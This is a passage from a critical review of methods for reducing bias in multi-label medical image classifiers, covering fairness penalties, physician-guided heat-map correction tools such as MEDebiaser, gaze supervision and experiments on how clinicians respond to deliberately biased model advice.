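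Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, designed a penalty specifically for several findings and several attributes at once. In each batch, and for each finding, it looks for the group whose ill patients have the lowest average probability, whether that group is women, Black patients or people over 65. It then compares the logits $\ell_i$ of those patients with the logits of all healthy patients:

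$$m_{+}=\ln\sum_{y_i=0}e^{\ell_i}+\ln\sum_{\substack{y_i=1\\ i\in\text{worst group}}}e^{-\ell_i}$$

A second margin, $m_{-}$, does the same for the group whose healthy patients have the highest average probability, comparing them with all ill patients. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{BCE}}+\lambda_{+}\max(0,m_{+})+\lambda_{-}\max(0,m_{-})$$

averaged over the findings. Suppose a batch has 50 healthy patients with a logit of −1 each, and one ill patient from the worst group. The penalty disappears only when the ill patient's logit exceeds 2.9, a probability of 0.95, so in practice it is almost always active. Unlike the simple penalty on average scores, $m_{+}$ doesn't reward the network for lowering the scores of ill patients in the better-off groups. In a batch of 64 images, though, the "worst group" may consist of one or two patients.

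The team tested it on effusion, enlarged heart and atelectasis in 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images. They measured disparity as the proportion by which the lowest sensitivity and false-alarm rate among the groups fell below the highest, where 0 means equality.

| Method | Disparity, averaged over age, race and sex | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.254 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.163 | −0.008 |
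| JTT | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.127 | −0.007 |

Halving the disparity with so little loss of accuracy is a good result, and general levelling down can't explain it. But Kurian and colleagues included only patients with at least one of the three findings. The test therefore has no healthy patients, and anyone with neither an effusion nor an enlarged heart must have atelectasis, which creates artificial links between the findings. The paper also gives the findings' prevalences as 25%, 20% and 20%, which is impossible in such a dataset, where they would have to add up to at least 100%. The penalty needs another test on patients not selected for these findings, preferably at a second hospital.

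Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, also try to equalise the reasons for a prediction. Each feature $z_k$ in the encoder's output contributes $w_kz_k$ to the logit. Among patients with the same label, let $\Delta_k$ be a group's average contribution from feature $k$ minus the average for all patients. Penalising only the output controls $|\sum_k\Delta_k|$, in which positive and negative differences can cancel. If one feature adds 0.6 more for ill women than for ill patients overall and another adds 0.5 less, the output differs by only 0.1. Özbulak and colleagues therefore add a second penalty proportional to $\sum_k|\Delta_k|$, which is 1.1 in this example.

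The researchers trained 960 models to recognise malignant skin lesions and glaucoma. Adding the second penalty lowered the largest difference in error rates between patient groups by 9% to 39%, for example from 6.0 to 3.7 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy. However, they tried 25 settings of each combined method and only five of each output-only method, then picked the fairest setting and threshold on the test data. The best of 25 attempts will usually beat the best of five even if the extra penalty does nothing. The second penalty might matter most at a new hospital, where a change in one feature could upset the cancellation, but they did not test that.

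BiasCareVL, a vision-language system from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, gives more weight to images it finds difficult. The weight is $e^{u}$, with

$$u=0.5\,(1-s)+l_{\text{Dice}}$$

where $s$ measures how well the image region matches its text description and $l_{\text{Dice}}$ is the error in outlining the region. During training, the program also simulates an expert's corrections on the most uncertain 30% of images, using the known correct outlines. The weighting applies only to the outlining task and doesn't use the patient's age, sex or race.

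On 406 chest X-rays with 26 findings, BiasCareVL's accuracy varied by 1.2 percentage points between racial groups and 5.7 between age groups. For three radiologists working alone, accuracy varied by 2.7 to 2.9 points between racial groups and 11.8 to 14.4 between age groups. Without a version of BiasCareVL trained without the weighting, it is impossible to tell whether the weighting contributed to the smaller differences. Accuracy can also be high even when a program misses every case of a rare finding. A program that never reported a finding present in six of the 406 images would be right 98.5% of the time.

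| Study | Comparison with a plain network | Test at another hospital | Findings predicted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, equally tuned | No | 1 |
| Zong and colleagues | Yes, equally tuned | Yes, for chest X-rays | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, equally tuned | Yes, five collections | 1, and 14 in an extra experiment |
| Mottez and colleagues | Yes, with standard settings | Yes, one collection | 4 |
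| Shu and colleagues | Yes, using images only | No | 1 |
| Kurian and colleagues | Yes, but they describe tuning only the penalty | No | 3 |
| Özbulak and colleagues | Yes, in a single setting | No | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | 26 |

### What changes with many findings

With 14 findings, three patient attributes and two kinds of error, a team has 84 gaps to monitor. Setting a separate threshold for each finding in every combination of two sexes, four age groups and three racial groups would require 336 thresholds. Yang and colleagues ran an extra experiment with 14 labels at once and got results similar to those from their single-finding networks, so using many labels doesn't seem to change the kind of problems that arise.

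Age might be useful evidence for one finding and a misleading shortcut for another, but adversarial training removes information about age for all findings because they share an encoder.

Someone has to decide which gaps matter. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in the first group, and 90% and 20% in the second. The second group has 10 fewer missed cases and 90 more false alarms. It is better off only if a missed case does more harm than nine false alarms. The answer will differ between a pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, and a mildly enlarged heart.

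Averaging gaps over findings hides differences in how harmful it is to miss each one. Suppose one network misses five more cases of pneumothorax in women than in men, and another misses five more cases of enlarged heart in women than in men. Judged by their average gap, the two networks are equally fair. But if clinicians consider a missed pneumothorax as harmful as 50 false alarms and a missed enlarged heart as harmful as five, the first network's gap is ten times as serious.

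When engineers don't ask how much each error or gap should count, the formulas they choose still set those weights. Mottez and colleagues picked their settings by subtracting the gaps for sex, age and race from the overall AUPRC, so one point of any gap counts as much as a one-point loss in overall AUPRC. Kurian and colleagues set thresholds by maximising Youden's index. This values a missed case at $(1-\pi)/\pi$ false alarms, where $\pi$ is the prevalence, which is four at a prevalence of 20% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. The weight given to a missed case therefore depends on how rare the finding is, regardless of how dangerous it is.

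## Interviews and user trials with physicians and engineers

Some engineers have built tools that let physicians correct a classifier directly, such as MEDebiaser for multi-label images. Shi and colleagues interviewed physicians and engineers, built the tool around their complaints, and tried it on chest X-rays and endoscopic images of the ear. The interviews explain well why such projects are slow. The evidence that the tool reduces bias is much weaker, partly because it depends on heat maps, which several other groups have found to be a poor guide to what a network relies on.

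### How the usual cycle breaks down

Five physicians and four engineers met for one group discussion of about an hour, led by a member of the research team. All had worked on medical machine learning with people from the other profession. Two of the physicians were cardiothoracic surgeons, and the others worked in ear, nose and throat medicine, orthopaedics and traditional Chinese medicine. None was a radiologist, although the tool's main test used chest X-rays.

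All five physicians stressed that images with several findings are complex. Three mentioned rare findings, and one surgeon said that doctors might see only a few cases of some conditions in several months. Three mentioned findings that occur together. The specialist in traditional Chinese medicine said that doctors can miss connected lesions, such as complications, unless they look carefully. The engineers described the same problem in terms of pixels, saying that the findings look alike, lie close together and may overlap, so a network has trouble separating them.

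A network can use one finding as evidence for another even when the two look nothing alike, so neither description quite fits the statistical problem. Closer attention to detail would help only with findings that a network confuses.

In the usual cycle, physicians label images, engineers train a network, physicians complain about the results and engineers adjust the network. One surgeon simplified medical terms for engineers but found that they still misunderstood. An engineer said that medical rules are often hard to turn into mathematics. Another surgeon could spot errors but had no way to fix them, and so trusted the software less. Six of the nine participants mentioned that physicians and engineers work differently. For example, physicians want results quickly, while training takes time and repeated adjustment. Engineers want detailed annotations, but one said that physicians often don't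 want to spend time making them.

One engineer recalled a model that had learned incorrect information because physicians had used it improperly, and one physician wanted engineers to double-check the results. Shi and colleagues therefore kept engineers in the process as reviewers instead of giving physicians full control.

An hour with nine people can reveal problems but can't show how common they are, and the participants may have been more polite about the other profession because its members were in the room. An engineer said that a model's errors often stem from its focus on the wrong areas, and this remark mattered most for the design. MEDebiaser was designed on the assumption that this is true and that moving the focus will correct the errors.

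### Heat maps and polygons

A physician starts by loading a set of images into MEDebiaser. The tool lists how common each finding is, draws a diagram of which findings occur together, and trains an ordinary network with one sigmoid per finding. It then displays heat maps for the validation images, showing which regions most influenced a prediction.

The tool makes these with a method called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of the network gives the strength of many features in each cell of a coarse grid. If $F_d(i,j)$ is the strength of feature $d$ in one cell, the heat map for a finding is

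$$H(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_d \gamma_d\,F_d(i,j)\Big)$$

where $\gamma_d$ measures how much the finding's logit would rise if feature $d$ became slightly stronger, averaged over the grid. A cell is hot if it contains features that raise the logit.

If a heat map looks reasonable, the physician accepts it and the tool stores the hot area as a polygon. If not, the physician draws a polygon around the correct area. Shi and colleagues chose polygons after a small usability test, where polygons took longer than rectangular boxes (19.7 seconds each versus 12.4) but were more accurate (0.92 versus 0.78).

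The tool then continues training on these images with a second term in the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_c\lambda_c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(H_c(i,j)-M_c(i,j)\big)^2$$

Here $M_c$ is 1 inside the polygon for finding $c$ and 0 outside it, and $N$ is the number of points compared. The weight $\lambda_c$ depends on how common the finding is, but Shi and colleagues don't give its formula. This omission matters because a weight that rose in proportion to frequency would favour the common findings. After each round the physician sees new heat maps and results, and decides whether to continue.

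This procedure has no obvious way to correct a false alarm. If a network reports pleural thickening because the patient has an effusion, there is no thickened pleura to draw a polygon around. Co-occurrence produces many errors of this kind. The paper also doesn't describe a way to reject a wrong label. Shi and colleagues consider noisy labels a minor problem in medicine, but radiologists' audits of ChestX-ray14, the dataset used in the paper, suggest otherwise.

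Each polygon also reflects only one physician's opinion. The radiologists' boxes in PadChest-GR differed so much that a heat map matching one reader's annotation perfectly would often look half wrong to another reader.

### Which images the physician sees first

Physicians will not check thousands of heat maps, so MEDebiaser offers three ways to rank them. The first starts with the images whose predicted probability is furthest from the correct answer. The second ranks images by how concentrated their heat maps are, on the assumption that a diffuse map indicates a problem. The third is meant to find labels that the network may confuse because they often occur together.

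For this third ranking, let $M_{cj}$ be the number of images that show both finding $c$ and finding $j$. The published score is

$$\text{score}_c=\frac{\sum_{j:\,M_{cj}>T}1/(M_{cj}+0.01)}{\sum_{k}1/(M_{ck}+0.01)}$$

where $T$ is a threshold that Shi and colleagues don't specify. They interpret a score near 1 as strong dependence on other findings and a high risk of error. A few small examples with a threshold of 10 show that it doesn't work this way.

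| Images shared with each of three other findings | Score, all three in the denominator | Score, only those above the threshold in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 0 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 100, 50, 9 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 100, 50, 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 1 | 1 |

Because the score uses inverse counts, the smallest count dominates it. A finding that shares 100 images with another scores almost 0 if it never occurs with a third. If the denominator covers only the findings above the threshold, the numerator and denominator are the same and every finding scores 1.

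The ear images from the user trial show the effect in real data. Fungal infection of the ear canal and wax blockage occur together in 75 images, more than any other pair. But if the denominator included all findings, both would score below 0.005 at any threshold, because each has at least one finding it never occurs with. Only inflammation of the ear canal, which occurs with all six other findings, could score higher.

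The formula also uses no information about the individual image, so every image would get the same score for a physician working on one finding. Three of the six physicians in the trial still sorted their images by this score, so the software may calculate something different from what the paper describes. It would make more sense to start with images that break the usual pattern, such as those with pleural thickening but no effusion, because relying on co-occurrence causes errors on these images.

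### The pleural thickening experiments

Shi and colleagues tested the heat-map term on about a tenth of ChestX-ray14. After they trained a DenseNet, physicians reviewed its predictions and chose 100 images, focusing on pleural thickening, a scarring of the lung's lining. The physicians marked all the relevant findings in these images with polygons. The researchers then continued training on the same 100 images with and without the heat-map term, which separates the effect of the polygons from that of extra training on the chosen images.

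They also varied how many images the physicians annotated and whether those focused on pleural thickening or were random.

| Further training | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 |
| 100 focused images, no heat-map term | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| 50 focused images, with heat-map term | 0.620 | 0.138 | 0.312 |
| 100 focused images, with heat-map term | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 |
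| 50 random images, with heat-map term | 0.610 | 0.131 | 0.295 |
| 100 random images, with heat-map term | 0.631 | 0.141 | 0.323 |

The 100 focused polygons gave the best result on every measure, but the test set had only about 1,120 images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) lists pleural thickening in 692 of 21,834 test images from the same collection, or 3.2%. At that rate, Shi and colleagues had about 35 cases, and adding the heat-map term raised the number detected from about 11 to 13, with roughly the same number of images flagged.

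With 35 cases, an AUROC of 0.613 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The margin for the difference between two networks tested on the same images is smaller, but a gain of 0.062 could still be due to chance. The other rows also suggest this, because 100 random images raised the AUROC more than 50 focused ones did, even though only about three of the random images would show pleural thickening.

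The reported sensitivities are hard to reconcile with 35 cases. One case more or less would change sensitivity by almost three percentage points, but the table lists both 0.320 and 0.323. Values this close require at least 250 cases, or averaging over several runs or findings, and Shi and colleagues mention neither.

A more serious question is where the 100 images came from. The physicians reviewed predictions for both the validation set and the test set before choosing the images, and the paper doesn't say that they chose only from the validation set. That set would have contained about 35 images with pleural thickening, and the two sets together only about 70, so either many of the 100 images did not show the finding or some came from elsewhere. If any came from the test set, the network trained on images that it was later tested on. Comparing the networks with and without the heat-map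 term would still be fair in one sense, because both trained on the same images, but polygons for test images could help a network memorise their labels. The paper also doesn't mention keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

Both networks are also weak. The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 averaged an AUROC of 0.847 over the 14 findings, though that average isn't directly comparable with a result for one difficult finding. Still, Shi and colleagues left out nine tenths of the collection. Training on those images would take no physician time and might help more than 100 polygons would.

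The experiments also provide little evidence about bias in any of its usual senses. Pleural thickening is not especially rare in ChestX-ray14, where hernia, pneumonia, fibrosis, oedema, emphysema and enlarged heart all have fewer images. Shi and colleagues report no results for the other 13 findings, which share an encoder with pleural thickening and could have got worse. They didn't test patients who have pleural thickening without the findings that usually accompany it. They also didn't compare results by sex or age, although the collection records both, but with 35 cases such a comparison would have been nearly useless.

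### The trial with ear specialists

For the user trial, six ear, nose and throat physicians each worked with an engineer on 3,084 endoscopic images of the ear. Only the physician operated the tool, and the two could talk only when they reviewed the results. The images originally had 12 labels, but the researchers kept only the seven with enough examples. This excluded the rarest findings, although the trial was partly about rare findings.

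All six pairs worked on foreign bodies in the ear canal. The physicians each marked 18 to 49 labels in three to five rounds, which took them 6 to 19 minutes, not counting the computer's training time. That comes to about 22 seconds per label. Three of the physicians had little or no experience with AI and still found the tool easy to use. Speed is the best argument for this kind of tool, since 100 labels would take less than 40 minutes at the same rate.

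Participants then rated the tool from 1 to 7.

| Question | Physicians | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce the effect of label imbalance? | 5.67 | 4.83 |
| Does it help to distinguish co-occurring findings? | 5.17 | 4.50 |
| Can physicians pass on their knowledge effectively? | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| Does it help the two professions collaborate? | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| Does it save time? | 5.67 | 4.83 |
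| Would you recommend using it in future? | 5.00 | 5.33 |

With six people in each group, the gap on label imbalance amounts to five points in total, so one or two sceptical engineers could account for most of it. Still, the gap has a plausible explanation: two engineers noted that the performance figures had hardly changed, while several physicians said that the heat maps had moved closer to the right places. In one example, the hot area shifted over two rounds until it covered a strand of hair. The loss rewards this movement, so the physicians saw the tool working as designed, but that doesn't necessarily make its diagnoses more accurate. Shi and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the ear images.

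A foreign body is also an easy case for this method because it is a single object with a clear outline. Emphysema changes both lungs, so a physician would have little to draw.

The trial had no control group. Participants compared the tool with their memory of earlier projects, so the ratings can't show whether it saves time over the usual cycle. The tool also displays test-set results after every round, and the physicians used them to decide whether to continue. If they stop when the results look good, those results will somewhat overstate the model's performance. Shi and colleagues recommend that engineers check each new version on separate data before a hospital uses it, which would solve this problem.

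Some comments were less favourable. One physician still didn't want to spend much time on annotation. Another found that the recommended images didn't always match clinical priorities and would have preferred groups of medically similar cases. The fastest physician felt that AI was already good enough to do the task alone, and drew rough outlines that a tool designed to learn from its users would also learn from.

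### Other ways to guide a network with expert marks

Faruqui and Dubey tested heat-map penalties on a larger scale in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), training 224 networks on seven findings, one finding at a time. The heat maps matched radiologists' boxes better, while accuracy stayed about the same. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) extends the method to 14 findings at once. Each finding has its own heat map, which the loss compares only with the boxes for that finding, so highlighting a box around the heart does not lower the loss for an effusion.

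Unlike MEDebiaser's, their penalty is the share of the strongest heat that falls outside the box. Suppose a heat map has 100 cells, each either hot or cold, and the finding occupies four of them.

| Hot cells | Squared difference (MEDebiaser) | Share outside the marked area (Faruqui and Dubey) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the four marked cells | 0 | 0 |
| One of the marked cells | 0.03 | 0 |
| One cell somewhere else | 0.05 | 1 |
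| The four marked cells and eight neighbours | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The squared difference penalises heat spread over a generous area around the finding more than a single spot of heat in the wrong place. Faruqui and Dubey's penalty seems better for small findings. It also doesn't force the heat to fill the whole marked area, which matters with boxes because they include healthy tissue.

They tested it on 15,000 Vietnamese chest X-rays with four types of network.

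| Network | Share of heat inside the boxes, without → with guidance | mAP, without → with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The heat maps changed enormously and the predictions much less. Three of the four networks gained in mAP, but Faruqui and Dubey trained each one only once, so some of the gain may be luck. They measured the heat maps with the same method that the loss used in training, and they acknowledge that better alignment doesn't prove that a network now uses the right evidence. They didn't test the networks at another hospital. Nearly all the annotations in this collection came from the same three radiologists, so guidance also makes the heat maps reflect those radiologists' habits.

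Guidance helped least where the box was far smaller than one cell of the heat map. Pleural thickening, which Shi and colleagues chose for their main experiment, is one of the two examples given, so it is among the findings least suited to this method.

*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) includes a method for choosing training images by how poorly the heat map overlaps with an expert's outline. This targets the supposed error more directly than MEDebiaser's rankings do. But the method needs the outlines first, so it can't reduce the number an expert has to draw.

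### Learning from where radiologists look

Eye tracking could spare physicians from drawing masks by hand. A camera records where a radiologist looks while reading an image, and engineers turn the record into a mask. *Weakly-supervised Medical Image Segmentation with Gaze Annotations* (2024) reports that annotating by gaze was 15.4% faster than other quick annotation methods for outlining polyps and the prostate. *Follow My Eye* (2022) used a radiologist's gaze to train classifiers and found significant gains with three types of network.

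Radiologists don't all look at the same places, however. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read the same 41 chest X-rays, and the correlation between their gaze paths was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. In *GazeRIB* (2026), Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. Five radiologists and three residents read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. The researchers blacked out everything a reader had not looked at, trained networks on the resulting images, and tested them on 2,897 complete X-rays and then, without retraining, on two outside collections. The networks graded lung disease from normal to severe, so the task was not multi-label.

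| Whose gaze | Change in F1, own hospital | Change in AUROC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | Change in AUROC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

The changes are in percentage points compared with networks trained without gaze. Pooling the gaze of several readers clearly worked better than using one reader's. The reader whose gaze helped most at the home hospital ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so copying the gaze of the "best" radiologist looks unwise.

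It is less clear whether gaze itself helped. Kittisut and colleagues trained only the final layers of the networks that didn't use gaze, but for the others they first retrained the whole network on the masked images. The extra training could explain much of the gain, and they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of gaze. Networks retrained on the same 80 images with random areas blacked out would have been a better comparison. Some of the gaze data also came from sessions in which readers saw an AI program's output, including its heat maps, next to the X-ray, which may have influenced where they looked. About 74% of the patients were Black, but the researchers didn't analyze the results by race, sex or age.

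Another drawback of gaze for multi-label classification is that, unlike a polygon, it isn't tied to a named finding. A radiologist who spends a long time on the edge of the lung may be looking at a pneumothorax, checking that there isn't one, or following a chest drain.

### Why a corrected heat map is weak evidence

All these methods share the engineer's assumption that a network makes mistakes because it relies on the wrong part of the image. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from it too, and tested it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays chosen so that 90% of the ill patients were X-rayed from the same direction (front to back or back to front), then tested them on images where this link was reversed. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the pneumonia, and the team tried several ways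 of making the networks ignore everything outside the boxes.

GradMask penalises sensitivity to pixels outside the box, much as the methods above penalise heat there. ActDiff instead makes a copy of each X-ray with the pixels outside the box shuffled, and its loss penalises any difference between the encoder's outputs for the two versions.

| Training method | AUROC, link reversed | Overlap of heat map and box, link reversed | AUROC when view and pneumonia were never linked |
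|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Trained only on the shuffled copies | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

ActDiff improved the predictions most, yet its heat maps overlapped least with the boxes. GradMask improved the heat maps but raised the network's predictions only to the level of guessing. Anyone who judged these networks by their heat maps would have rejected the one that predicted best. However, ActDiff did much worse than ordinary training when there was no misleading link to remove.

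A second experiment, on enlarged hearts, gave a less stark result. Here the misleading link was with the hospital. GradMask and ActDiff both improved the heat maps and raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. But training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUROC, 0.77, with only slightly better heat maps. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts, so their results don't prove that heat maps and generalisation are never related.

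A correct-looking heat map is probably only weak evidence that a network uses the right features, because it shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The view and the scanner change the look of the whole image, including the lungs, so a network that predicts pneumonia from that texture may still produce a heat map over the lungs. A chest drain often lies in the same space as the air of a pneumothorax, so a correct-looking heat map could come from a network that detects either the air or the drain.

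*PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) illustrates the mistake. It applies seven heat-map methods to a multi-label chest X-ray classifier and concludes that the predictions come from relevant anatomy, not from confounders in the dataset, partly because the heat for pneumothorax lies along the edge of the lung. The maps also come only from confirmed positive images, so they leave out the false positives, where reliance on a confounder would be easiest to see.

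Heat maps don't seem to reveal individual errors either. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and examined 303,768 predictions from each, using X-rays from the original hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly the heat in each map was concentrated on the chest rather than the arms, neck or background, then tested whether this measure could separate correct positive predictions from false alarms. A score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

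| DenseNet, positive predictions | Concentration of heat on the chest | Distance of the score from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At Stanford the heat maps were also no better than guessing (0.487). The network's confidence was a better guide, and adding the heat-map measure to it helped negligibly at best. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's positive predictions were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive predictions reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it only to 50%.

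Chapagai and colleagues also explain why a heat map adds so little in a DenseNet. This type of network averages each feature over the grid and then takes a weighted sum to get the logit. If $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$, $b$ the constant and $n$ the number of cells, then $\gamma_d=w_d/n$, and before the negative values are set to zero the cells of the heat map add up to

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_d \gamma_d\,F_d(i,j)=z-b$$

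The map is the logit, minus a constant, spread over the image. It can show which region contributed most, but it isn't independent evidence of whether the prediction is right. When software rescales the map so that its highest value is always 1, the size of the logit is lost, and a low-scoring finding can look as vivid as a high-scoring one.

At all three sites, among the findings that the DenseNet had not reported, those that were present had more concentrated heatmaps than those that were truly absent. The evidence for these missed findings was clear but fell just short of the threshold. A physician who started with the most diffuse maps would therefore tend to reach them last. Of MEDebiaser's three rankings, the one by predicted probability is the safest.

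The measure that Chapagai and colleagues used is crude, since a network can concentrate on the chest and still pick the wrong part of it. A radiologist who looks at the heat map might notice more, but a physician's impression isn't a reliable test of the map either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, compared heat-map methods by altering the images and recording how the predictions changed. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on how the researchers ran the test, and they concluded that clinical plausibility can't establish the quality of an explanation. A map that looks absurd may accurately show how a flawed network makes its predictions, and physicians need to see such maps.

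### Audits that start from errors

Physicians differ in how useful they find heat maps. One of the ear specialists who tried MEDebiaser said simple heat maps are usually enough. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven clinicians reviewed the heat maps of a network that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained of broad, generic highlights, heat outside the relevant muscles and incomplete coverage. Five distrusted the network completely and the other two tended to distrust it. The ear specialists may have been more forgiving because they could change what they didn't like, but the areas their heat maps had to highlight were also much easier to locate.

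The clinicians' distrust may have been justified, but they can't identify the shortcut from an unconvincing heat map. In the most productive audit of a chest X-ray classifier so far, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues started with the network's errors and uncovered the effect of chest drains.

In an audit like this, the physician identifies what the missed cases have in common, which requires medical knowledge but no knowledge of neural networks. The engineer then tests the suspicion, for example by pasting the suspected object into other images. If the pattern is strong, the physician doesn't need to read many images. For example, if 80% of the detected cases and 20% of the missed ones have a drain, a sample of 20 images from each group will show about 16 drains in the detected cases and 4 in the missed ones. A weaker pattern, or one in a rare finding, would require far more images than most physicians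 have time to read.

Once the audit has identified a shortcut, engineers can choose a remedy that fits it, such as adding images of untreated patients or calibrating separately for patients with drains. If the network has learned the wrong links between diseases, physicians can provide a table of the links they know, as in the expert matrix described earlier. Polygons are more suitable if the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

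These tasks compete for physicians' time. At the reported speeds, in the 37 minutes needed for 100 polygon labels, one radiologist could instead relabel about 65 chest X-rays or review a similar number of missed cases. None of these studies compares how much each task improves a classifier.

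## Studies of clinicians working with biased models

Clinicians can overrule a model that is still biased after training, but experiments so far suggest that they catch only some of its errors. Experiments are needed to measure this because a stored dataset doesn't record what a clinician would have done after seeing a wrong answer.

### Deliberately biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause. A patient could have more than one cause.

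The clinicians judged two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

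| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. According to MDedge, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians accepted diagnoses the patient didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heat maps obvious, because they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

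Clinicians' average accuracy can rise even when biased predictions harm one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients are over 80 and only they get biased predictions. By these figures, the clinicians' overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, while their accuracy for patients over 80 would fall by 11.3 points. The size of the effect on a real ward is uncertain, because this was an online survey of fairly young clinicians (median age 34), none recruited as radiologists.

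Heat maps may add little for specialists who already see a model's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### When the model withholds an answer

If clinicians can't recognise misleading predictions, the software could hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. Some clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the software replaced each wrong prediction with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician, but still showed its predictions for the other diagnoses.

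The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so their filter was better than any a hospital could have. About 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the filter would hide the prediction.

| Treatment decisions | Unaided | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false-positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
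| Missed treatment (false-negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The accuracy of 55% may be slightly too low, because the two error rates below it imply 58% to 59%. Each row comes from a separate statistical model, which could explain the mismatch.

Clinicians seem to have read a missing answer as a "no", although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily. If so, the problem is specific to multi-label software, where one answer can be missing while others are visible. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians,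 so familiarity with such tools may not explain the difference.

### Experience and trust among readers of images

Wrong suggestions mislead radiologists too, especially inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some scans.

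| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right → wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderate | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| Extensive | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

Each percentage in the last column is based on only 30 readings.

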